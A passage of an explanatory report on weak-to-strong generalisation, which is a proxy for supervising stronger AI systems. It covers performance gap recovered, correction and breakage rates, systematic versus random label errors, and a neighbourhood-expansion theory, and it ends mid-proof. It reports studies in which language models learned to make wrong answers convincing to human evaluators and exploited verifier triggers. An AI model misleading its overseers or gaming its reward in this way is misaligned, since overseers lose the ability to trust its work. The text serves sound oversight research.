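# Why weak-to-strong generalisation succeeds or fails, and the role of errors in weak supervision

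## The experiment, its measure and the puzzle it poses

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model trains on answers from a less capable model, some of them wrong, and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023. It has since become a test case for the AI safety problem of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The effect is puzzling because training rewards the stronger model only for reproducing the weaker model's answers, whether or not they are right. How far the stronger model surpasses those answers depends on which of the mistakes it copies, and theorists have proposed several mechanisms to explain why it doesn't copy them all.

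### Teacher, student and strong ceiling

Developers train a language model in stages. The first is pretraining, which gradually adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. In the process, the model acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The second stage, fine-tuning, is shorter. Developers use a set of labelled examples for one task and adjust the parameters so that the model's outputs move closer to the labels. An example might be a science question with a proposed answer, labelled "correct" or "incorrect". Fine-tuning can teach the model a new ability or bring out one it acquired in pretraining. The literature calls the latter elicitation.

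The standard experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For each task they fine-tuned three models:

- The **teacher** is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and these weak labels contain its mistakes.
- The **student** is a larger pretrained model, fine-tuned on the weak labels alone.
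- The **strong ceiling** is the performance of a second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels.

All three then answer the same held-out test questions, which the researchers mark against the correct answers. On the language tasks the weak labels are probabilities, so a teacher that puts the chance of "correct" at 80% supplies the label 0.8.

Burns and colleagues designed the experiment as a stand-in for a situation they could not study directly, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Companies steer chat models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones, but it may stop working when a model writes, say, a million lines of code too complicated for any reviewer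 to follow. The reviewer will then mark some bad work as good. In the experiment, a small model takes the reviewer's place, and a large model, the student, takes the place of the system under review. Because the tasks have known answers, the researchers can measure how well the student did, which nobody could do in the real case. The analogy is imperfect, not least because future models may imitate human errors more easily than current large models imitate the errors of small ones.

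### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score each student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

Each term is performance on the test set, usually accuracy. A PGR of 0 means the student performs no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The PGR can fall outside that range. It is negative when a student does worse than its teacher, and it can also exceed 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. That student scored 81.5%, while a score of 75.2% on the same problems corresponded to a PGR of 0.07. These figures imply that the teacher's score and the ceiling were less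 than six points apart, so one point of accuracy changes the PGR by about 0.18.

PGR can also fall while the gain in accuracy rises. In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label pictures for two students. Both students were simple classifiers on top of DINO models, which learn from images without labels. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other gained nearly twice as much, reaching 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42.

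The ceiling is an estimate that a student could exceed. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 teacher–student pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. On average the teacher scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, which makes the PGR about 0.46. But the teachers were right on some questions that the ceiling models got wrong. A student that was right whenever either the teacher or the ceiling model was right would score 89.2%.

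### Corrections and breakages

PGR gives the size of a gain and hides its make-up. Two rates bring that out. The correction rate is the share of the teacher's wrong answers that the student gets right. The breakage rate is the share of the teacher's right answers that the student gets wrong. A student's accuracy can differ from its teacher's only through these two routes, so:

gain over the teacher = (teacher error rate × correction rate) − (teacher accuracy × breakage rate)

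Take a teacher that answers 1,000 two-choice questions with 70% accuracy, and a student with a correction rate of 40% and a breakage rate of 5%:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Teacher wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The student corrects 120 of the supervisor's wrong answers but gets 35 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. This net gain of 85 brings its accuracy to 78.5%. If the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 8.5 / 20 = 0.425. Agreement, the share of questions the two models answer alike, is 84.5%. This includes the 665 questions both get right and the 180 both get wrong, because with only two choices, two wrong answers must be the same.

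So a student can agree with its teacher often, here copying three fifths of the teacher's errors, and still close more than two fifths of the gap. We need the teacher's accuracy to interpret an agreement figure. A student that made no errors would agree with this teacher on 70% of questions, those the teacher gets right. Agreement above that level indicates copied errors. Here the excess is 14.5 points, which is the 18 points of copied errors minus the 3.5 points of broken answers.

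The identity also shows why good teachers are hard to beat. The student outperforms its teacher only if the ratio of its correction rate to its breakage rate exceeds the ratio of the teacher's accuracy to its error rate. That threshold is 2.3 for a teacher with 70% accuracy and 19 for one with 95% accuracy, because the more accurate teacher leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to break.

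Real models can come out close to the worked example. Goel and colleagues sorted their test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model had answered correctly, and measured the student's accuracy in each group:

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | about 97% | 42.2% |
| Teacher wrong | 71.9% | about 12% |

Weighting these figures by the group sizes that the average accuracies imply gives a correction rate of about 41% and a breakage rate of about 5%. These estimates are rough, since averages over tasks do not combine exactly, and the two rates would produce a gain of nearly five points, whereas the measured gain was 3.3. The figures also describe favourable cases, because Goel and colleagues dropped three weaker teachers after finding that training on those teachers' labels lowered the student's accuracy on some tasks. They also added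 a term to the loss that favours confident answers. The student mostly corrects the teacher's errors on questions that the larger model can answer after training on correct labels. When both that model and the teacher are wrong, the student is right only 12% of the time, and Goel and colleagues attribute much of that to chance.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Those models are now several generations old, but their results matter here because they raised the question this report examines. The student outperformed its teacher in almost every combination of task, teacher and student, by a margin that varied greatly with the task.

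The language tasks were 22 public datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning, inference and sentiment. Each was converted into two-choice questions with balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers and far larger students. It rose as either the teacher or the student grew, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the gap.

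In the chess task, the models received the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were similar in size. For a given teacher, the PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Some students trained on labels from very weak teachers did worse than the same pretrained model without any fine-tuning.

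The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot responses a human labeller preferred. Reward models supply the score that reinforcement learning from human feedback optimises, so this task was the closest to the application that motivated the work. It also had the poorest results. The PGR was usually around 0.1 and almost never passed 0.2, even when the student was only a little larger than its teacher.

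On all three tasks, agreement between student and teacher was high, often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. By the arithmetic above, the students were copying some of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the weak labels and trained on the same objective.

The basic effect has held up on other models. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a gap to recover. On four others, all three models were already near perfect. Human preferences have remained difficult for established methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data and reached a PGR of only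 0.23. Nine AI agents, with unlimited access to the scoring server, then found a method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but that a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought no statistically significant improvement. A high PGR on one dataset is therefore only weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

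### Why perfect training would produce no gain

A student that fitted its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0, because it would repeat all of the teacher's errors and add none. Burns and colleagues expect plain fine-tuning to produce this result in the limit of unlimited data, and the training objective favours it. In the example of the 70% teacher, a student that always gave the true answer would match 70% of the teacher's labels, the student with 78.5% accuracy matches 84.5% of them, and a perfect imitator matches them all. The imitator therefore scores best on the training objective, although it is the least accurate of the three.

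This differs from textbook overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones, because PGR is measured on a separate test set, as EleutherAI points out. The teacher is a fixed function from inputs to labels, so a large enough student with enough examples could learn the whole function and reproduce the teacher's mistakes even on questions that neither model was trained on. Some evidence suggests that more examples do push students that way. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large-scale experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain, even where the student had much more capacity than the teacher.

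Two older lines of research resemble weak-to-strong generalisation but pose an easier problem. In distillation, a small student copies a larger and better teacher, so failing to match the teacher usually lowers the student's accuracy. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. In the weak-to-strong case, all of the gain comes from that failure. In learning with random label noise, nothing in the input predicts which labels are wrong, so the errors average out as data accumulates. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, got above 90% accuracy on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one. A weak model's errors, however, depend on the input, and more data can make them easier to learn.

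An explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation therefore has to show what stops the student from fitting the teacher's errors, and why the same obstacle does not stop it from learning the task. The second part is easy to overlook. Too little data, too few training steps or too little capacity would each keep a student from matching its teacher exactly, but would not necessarily make it more accurate than the teacher. For that, its departures from the teacher have to fall mainly on the teacher's errors. The student in the example departs from its teacher on 15.5% of questions and gains 8.5 points. If it departed on the same number of questions picked at random, its correction and breakage rates would both be 15.5%, and its accuracy would drop from 70% to 63.8%.

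OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which reported the original experiments, argues that the weak labels only have to elicit an ability the strong pretrained model already has. This explains fairly well where the student's correct answers come from. It only partly explains why the student doesn't copy the teacher's mistakes, since a strong model might also have features that predict them. EleutherAI puts the same idea in terms of probability. The weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rule than for the true one, but the student's prior favours the true one. On that account, the gain lasts only until the evidence outweighs the prior.

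More recent theory studies the teacher's errors directly. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises one key mechanism from earlier work: the student inherits the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent with its own features, and may filter out the rest. If that is right, researchers cannot predict how well a student will do from its teacher's accuracy alone. Two teachers that make the same number of errors could produce very different students if they make different kinds of errors. Researchers can test this by changing the kind of error while holding the number fixed.

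## Which of the teacher's errors the student copies

Suppose a teacher labels two-choice questions and gets 30% of them wrong, at random. Among 25 questions that look alike to the student and share a true answer, the majority label is right about 98% of the time, so a student that goes with the majority can be far more accurate than its labels. Now suppose the teacher makes the same number of errors, but all on the questions with the longest prompts. In any group of 25 of those questions, every label is wrong, so the majority is too. More data does not help, because prompt length predicts the errors.

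More examples can overcome random label errors, but not errors concentrated on one kind of question. Suppose the two answers are 0 and 1, and the teacher flips each label with probability η. Questions whose true answer is 1 then have an average label of 1 − η, and the others have an average label of η. The gap between the averages is 1 − 2η, or 0.4 when η is 30%. This is smaller than the gap of 1 that correct labels would give, so the student needs more examples to detect it, but it stays positive for any flip rate below one half. If the teacher instead mislabels every long prompt and no short ones, the gap is 1 on short prompts and −1 on long ones, and more examples don't correct the sign.

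An error is random if no feature of the input predicts it, and systematic if it follows a pattern in the input. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward signals in reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction and says that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. Whether a student can learn a pattern also depends on its features, which may track the pattern in one model but not in another. Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students equally good at the task, the one better at imitating the teacher will generalise worse.

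*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a small mathematical example for students that fit a linear function to fixed features. In two hypothetical cases, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's squared error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student's features can represent the largest component of the teachers' error. In a simulation with many teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Both results come from synthetic data, and the paper leaves open how often real teachers behave this way.

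### Probes that can copy their teacher exactly

Burns and colleagues ran the cleanest test with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal features. They passed SciQ, a set of science questions, through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the vector of internal features for each question. The teacher probe used only the first k features. The student probe used those and more, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. The teachers trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 questions for the students.

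The students gained little. They agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right, a sign that they copied its errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students were trained on finite data with a light penalty on large weights.

For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until their error rate matched each teacher's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. The features, type of classifier and error rate were the same as before, so the pattern of the errors must account for the difference.

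A third run combined the two conditions by randomly flipping some of the labels from the teacher with 300 features. A student with all the features, trained on these labels, recovered roughly the accuracy that the teacher had before the flips. The student removed the added noise but kept the teacher's own mistakes, as the algebra above predicts. At each input, the noisy labels average out to the teacher's answer, even where that answer is wrong.

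This may explain why one remedy failed in the main experiments. Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, hoping to make them harder for students to imitate. The students did imitate the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Adding noise obscures a systematic error for a while but does not remove it.

The probes are an extreme case, since the student's features include all of the teacher's by construction. Two separately pretrained language models share some features and differ in others, so a real student probably copies some of its teacher's errors and corrects others.

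### Six error patterns at the same error rate

Burns and colleagues then moved to fine-tuned language models and compared six sets of labels per dataset. All six had the error rate of a real weak model. They differed in where the errors fell:

- on the questions that the weak model actually gets wrong
- on random questions
- on the questions with the longest prompts
- on the questions with the shortest prompts
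- on the questions where the strong ceiling model is least confident
- on the questions where the ceiling model is most confident and right.

PGR varied widely between the six error patterns. Even before any training, the patterns differ in how they relate to what the student knows. If the errors fall where the ceiling model is least confident, the student has little knowledge to correct them with. If they fall instead where that model is confidently right, the student has the knowledge, but the labels contradict it on the questions it could answer best. The two length patterns have no particular connection to that knowledge, and test only whether the student picks up an easy rule.

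The researchers also tracked how often the student agreed with the teacher during training. When the errors came from a real weak model, the student often improved at first and later began to learn the teacher's mistakes. When the errors were on the longest prompts, it learned them much faster. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout, learning the task without learning the flipped labels. A real teacher's errors thus seem to be learnable, but harder to learn than a rule about length. The section on early stopping covers how to stop training before the student learns the mistakes.

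The label on a long prompt is the opposite of the true answer, so to copy the length errors, a student must work out the true answer and reverse it whenever the prompt is long. It can do this only after it has learned a good deal about the task. Real teachers probably make different errors, for instance by relying on a cue that usually works. Burns and colleagues warn against reading too much into the favourable patterns too. Errors from which students generalise well are trivial to choose, random noise being the obvious example, but they look little like the errors of human supervisors.

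### Prompts that state the teacher's answer

All of these comparisons changed the pattern of the errors by changing the labels. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the labels the same but made them easy to predict. They ended every prompt with a sentence in which a speaker says whether they think the answer is correct or incorrect and asks what the model thinks. The speaker always gave the teacher's verdict, so the student could match every label by repeating what the speaker said.

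When the prompt included the teacher's verdict, the student copied it almost perfectly. Average PGR across tasks was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original prompts. Adding a confidence loss, which rewards confident answers even where they contradict the teacher, had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original prompts. With the verdict in the prompt, the average with this loss was only 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

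This is strong evidence that a student's superior knowledge does not protect it from copying its teacher's errors when it has an easy way to predict the teacher's labels. The student had the same pretraining and the same labels, errors included, but it lost nearly all of its gain once the labels became easy to predict. However, the sentence made the correct labels as easy to copy as the wrong ones, so the student did not need to learn the task at all. The experiment therefore represents a student that already has a model of its teacher, and it does not show what happens when only the errors are easy to predict.

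Burns and colleagues included this test because future systems may be in a similar position. Pretraining text contains much about what people believe and how they judge things, so a capable model may already have good features for predicting a human supervisor's judgements. Few documents describe how a small language model misjudges science questions. Large models may therefore have avoided imitating their supervisors' errors in the main experiments partly because they had few features for predicting those errors.

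### Larger students copied fewer errors

Agreement between student and teacher is easier to interpret when we separate the questions the teacher got right from those it got wrong. On two-choice questions, agreement equals one minus the breakage rate where the teacher is right, and one minus the correction rate where it is wrong. In the earlier example of a teacher with 70% accuracy, these two levels of agreement were 95% and 60%.

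Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with the teacher on their language tasks, both where the teacher was right and where it was wrong. Agreement fell as the student grew larger relative to the teacher, especially where the teacher was wrong. They found the same trend when they measured the loss instead of counting matching answers. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, the student's test answers matched the true answers more often than they matched the teacher's.

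On a two-choice question, a student that does not copy an error has corrected it, so "larger students copy fewer errors" means almost the same as "larger students correct more". The result therefore does not show that large models are unable to fit the mistakes of small ones. They may be able to represent those mistakes but find the true answers easier to learn. Burns and colleagues suggest only that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. Larger students also copied no fewer errors when the teacher's answer was in the prompt.

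Chess is another reason for caution, because there the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student grew. Lower agreement with the teacher's errors also guarantees a correction only when there are two options. A chess position allows many moves, so a student can avoid its teacher's bad move and play a different bad one.

The examples students trained on make it easier to judge whether they can fit the teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues looked at training questions that the teacher had labelled wrongly but a ceiling model answered correctly. Their students copied the teacher's errors on 44% of these questions, but on only 28% of comparable test questions. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, students followed the teacher on 59% of the training questions and 42% of the test questions. In both cases, the students' answers on new questions were closer to what their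 pretraining would suggest.

So these students fitted many of their teachers' errors, even with a confidence loss that discourages this. Some of what they fitted was specific to individual training questions and did not carry over to new ones, so it does little harm on a test. Test performance suffers mainly from errors that the student learns as a general rule.

### Model-made errors against random flips

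Later work has repeated the basic contrast in other fields. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model, to label medical images. They then trained image classifiers on its labels together with a small number of expert labels. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on expert labels flipped at random at the same error rate. The scores below are AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover different numbers of added expert labels, up to 1,000.

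| Images | Wrong labels | AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, 2 classes | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 8 classes | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The tissue images are the closest match to the two-choice questions above. BiomedCLIP scores about 0.84 on them, and students of six architectures, from 8 to 89 million parameters, learned from it and scored almost the same, between 0.841 and 0.865. Labels flipped at random did far less damage. A student trained with ten expert labels and 50,000 labels of which more than a quarter were randomly wrong scored 0.946. Expert labels alone gave 0.936 with 1,000 images and 0.970 with 5,000, so the 50,000 noisy labels were about as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 correct ones.

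The gap is wider on skin lesions but harder to interpret. BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant or benign, and the researchers spread that judgement over eight diagnoses, so some of the loss must come from labels with too little detail.

The result reversed on the chest X-rays because most of the findings are rare, which the simple contrast between random and systematic errors leaves out. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a condition, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels would leave about 36 true positives and add about 269 false ones, so only 12% of the positive labels would be right. BiomedCLIP's labels came from a general judgement of whether an X-ray looked abnormal, which is crude but at least related to every lung condition on the list. The random errors would still average out with unlimited data, but in 5,000 weak labels, a condition that affects one patient in 500 would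 appear about ten times, too few for a useful majority.

The experiment isolates the effect of the error pattern, but it does not test weak-to-strong generalisation, because the students were smaller than the model that labelled their data. It also adds a condition to the opening example, which is that random errors are harmless only when the student has enough examples of each kind for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

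In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers mathematics or programming problems and an automatic checker, or verifier, rewards the answers it accepts. A faulty verifier takes the place of the weak teacher. *Checking the Checkers* explains that random verifier errors scale the training signal by one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, much as random flips shrink the gap between average labels. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, the factor is 0.7, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

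*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of deliberate verifier errors on models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random errors delayed learning but left final performance about the same, as did a systematic error that denied the reward to correct answers in English. Systematic false positives, which reward wrong answers that contain some trigger, were much worse. They made performance level off early or collapse, depending on the trigger.

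A systematic error therefore does not always make training fail, even when it is easy to learn. If the verifier denies credit for English answers, the model can still earn the reward by answering correctly in another language. But if the verifier gives credit for a trigger, the model can produce the trigger more often and so cause more errors. Students in the standard weak-to-strong experiment cannot change how often errors occur, because they train on a fixed set of labels. These results therefore probably overstate the harm that the same errors would do in that experiment.

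They also show how to interpret more reassuring results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) redrew its controlled noise each time training returned to a problem, so the verifier could be wrong about a problem on one pass and right on the next. Such a verifier lacks the persistent errors that a model can learn to exploit.

### Errors that the two models already share

A student may also give the teacher's wrong answer before it has trained on any weak labels. Training then reinforces the mistake, because neither the labels nor the student's own knowledge contradicts it. How much a student can correct should therefore depend on how much its initial errors overlap with the teacher's.

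Goel and colleagues measured the overlap with a score they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two models of the given accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of two-choice questions by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they in fact agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities, not just their final answers.)

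Goel and colleagues computed the similarity of teacher and student before weak-to-strong training and compared it with the student's later gain. The more similar the two models were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. This correlation overstates how well similarity explains the gain, because they measured the gain from the student's own starting accuracy, which averaged 75.1%. A student that starts far behind its teacher tends both to differ from it and to have more to learn. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation.

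Similarity also varied much more between tasks than between model pairs on the same task, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the tasks, such as how clear their questions are. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to its teacher without changing its abilities, which nobody knows how to do cleanly.

Models from one family have especially similar weaknesses. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, collected wrong answers to mathematics problems and had a language model sort the mistakes into categories. They then ranked the categories by frequency for small and large models:

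| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B to 7B, individually | Qwen 72B | 0.79–0.84 | 7–8 |
| Qwen, combined | Qwen 72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama, 1B to 8B, individually | Llama 70B | 0.74–0.81 | 7–8 |
| Llama, combined | Llama 70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama, combined | Qwen 72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen, combined | Llama 70B | 0.43 | 4 |

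Wu and colleagues compared how often each kind of mistake occurs, not which questions it occurs on. Two models could both make mostly arithmetic slips but never on the same problem, in which case the student could still correct the teacher everywhere. Wu and colleagues also did not train any model on another's labels. Their data therefore do not show that a teacher from another family is better because the student shares fewer of its mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the teachers and students came from one family, and the larger students still corrected more errors than the smaller ones.

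Studies that compare answers question by question also find that models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. For one pair with no publicly known connection, this happened more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting corrected so little because the models' errors were far from independent. Labels from several teachers would have the same problem, since a majority vote keeps any mistake that most of the teachers share.

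Models' errors seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend. If it continues, a strong student will share more of a fairly strong teacher's errors, leaving fewer for it to correct. But these comparisons are between models of similar ability, and a much weaker teacher may make many mistakes that its student does not.

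### Human errors

Burns and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment with labels from people, such as eight- and nine-year-old schoolchildren. This would be a useful test because the case for concern depends on human errors being both systematic and easy for a model to predict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes real annotation errors as often systematic and ambiguous, unlike the random answers researchers commonly use in their place.

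The most direct evidence that models can learn human weaknesses comes from reinforcement learning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained language models on question answering and programming, once with an imperfect reward and once with a reward based on the correct answers. With the correct reward, the models gave more right answers, but approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or even fell. With the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, but evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, because the models had learned to make them convincing.

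These models, like those that learned a verifier's trigger, could search for whatever earned approval, which a student trained on a fixed set of labels cannot do. But the experiment shows that the evaluators' mistakes followed patterns that a model could learn. A student that predicts human labels could in principle learn the same patterns, and would then approve the answers that fooled its teachers.

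## How correctly labelled neighbours correct wrong labels

A student can correct random label errors because it sees many examples that look alike to it, most of them correctly labelled. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends this idea to systematic errors. If a mislabelled example closely resembles correctly labelled ones, a student that treats similar examples alike cannot fit the wrong label without getting those wrong too. On this account, the student corrects an error if enough of its neighbours are correctly labelled, and can otherwise copy it.

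### A teacher that looks for two words

The teacher in their main example is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. Lang and colleagues call the reviews it labels "covered" and the rest "uncovered". They used the IMDb dataset, which has 25,000 training reviews, half of them positive. The rule covers only 6% of reviews, and some of its labels are wrong. For example, it labels "Watching it was an incredible burden" positive.

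A student trained on the covered reviews can improve on the rule in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on covered examples. In coverage expansion, it also does well on uncovered examples. The experiments of Burns and colleagues involve only pseudolabel correction, because their teachers label every example.

Lang and colleagues trained two students on the rule's labels, with these accuracies:

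| Reviews (share of all reviews) | Rule | Bag-of-words student | Sentence-embedding student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative (4%) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Covered, positive (2%) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Uncovered, negative (46%) | no label | 100% | 85.8% |
| Uncovered, positive (48%) | no label | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |
| All, after training on correct labels | – | 84.9% | 89.4% |

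The bag-of-words student gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can match every weak label by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It copied the rule exactly on covered reviews and labelled every uncovered review negative.

The other student is a linear classifier on sentence embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. These vectors have no separate entry for each word, so this student could not reproduce the rule exactly. It learned something closer to the general sentiment of a review.

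The bag-of-words student failed because its features made the rule easy to copy. It was able to do better, since both students reach about 85% or more when they train on correct labels. The training procedure also matters. For instance, a penalty on large weights might have pushed that student to spread its weight over other words that often accompany "incredible" and "horrible".

If we assume the rule guesses at random on uncovered reviews, its overall accuracy is about 52%, and the embedding student's PGR is about 0.8. Nearly all of the student's gain over the rule comes from coverage expansion. On covered reviews, the student clearly improved on the rule only for negative ones. Its average gain on positive reviews was two points, which is less than the 4.6-point standard deviation between training runs.

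### Why earlier bounds allowed no gain

An error bound is a proven upper limit on a student's error. Researchers in weak supervision, who train models on labels from rules like this one, already had such bounds, but Lang and colleagues show that these could not explain the gain. Suppose the rule covers a share P(S) of examples, leaves a share P(T) uncovered and has error rate α on those it covers. If the two classes are balanced, and the rule covers them equally often and errs on them equally often, a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues becomes:

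student error ≤ P(S) × 4α(1 − α) + P(T)

When α is 0.2, the factor 4α(1 − α) is 0.64, more than three times the labels' error rate. The factor exceeds α whenever α is below 0.75, so the bound can't show that a student corrects a useful teacher's errors. The second term counts every uncovered example as an error, although random guesses would get half of them right. With 6% coverage, the bound is at least 94%, while the embedding student's error was 18%.

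Another 2020 bound, by Wei and colleagues, can show that a student corrects its teacher's wrong labels, because it already uses similarity between examples. But they designed it for a teacher that labels every example. The rule leaves some reviews unlabelled, and we would have to count each of those as a teacher error. The bound allows errors on fewer than a third of each class, so the rule would have to label more than two thirds of the reviews in each class.

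Theories of random label noise don't fit this case either, because the rule always gives the same review the same label.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The theory of Lang and colleagues rests on three definitions:

- The **neighbourhood** of an example is a set of examples similar to it. Any notion of similarity will do if it is symmetric. Two texts might be neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other, or if their representations lie within a fixed distance.
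- A student is **robust** at an example if it gives that example and all its neighbours the same answer.
- **Expansion** measures how well the neighbourhoods connect two sets of examples, A and B. The pair satisfies (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B, the neighbours of U make up more than c times that share of A.

If c is 0.8, for example, the neighbours of any half of B make up more than 40% of A. The parameter q exempts small subsets, which might have few neighbours by chance. Since U can be the whole of B, c cannot exceed 1.

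For pseudolabel correction, B contains the covered examples of one true class that the teacher labelled correctly, and A contains those of the same class that it mislabelled. A high c means that the mislabelled examples are well mixed with the correctly labelled ones. The theorem requires expansion only for subsets of B that some possible student gets right and is robust on.

Of the error patterns in the previous section, random label flips give high expansion, because most neighbours of a mislabelled example keep their correct labels. Expansion is low when the teacher mislabels every long prompt, because a paraphrase of a long prompt is usually long too and has the same wrong label.

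### The correction theorem

Take the covered examples of one true class. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, which must be below one half, and let d be the share on which the student disagrees with the weak label. Let ρ be the share on which the student is not robust. The theorem has three conditions:

- The correctly labelled examples expand to the mislabelled ones as described above, with some c above 0.
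- The exempted share q is below ¾(1 − 2α).
- The share of examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Then:

student error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2) + ρ × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Without expansion, the best general upper bound on a student's error is d + α, because every disagreement with the teacher could be a new mistake. For a fully robust student, expansion lowers this bound by 3cα/2.

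The proof is short when the student is fully robust. Start with the correctly labelled examples that the student also gets right. Their share of all correctly labelled examples is one minus the breakage rate. By expansion, they have neighbours among at least c times that share of the mislabelled examples. The student gives those neighbours the same answer, and since they belong to the same class, the answer is right for them too. Therefore:

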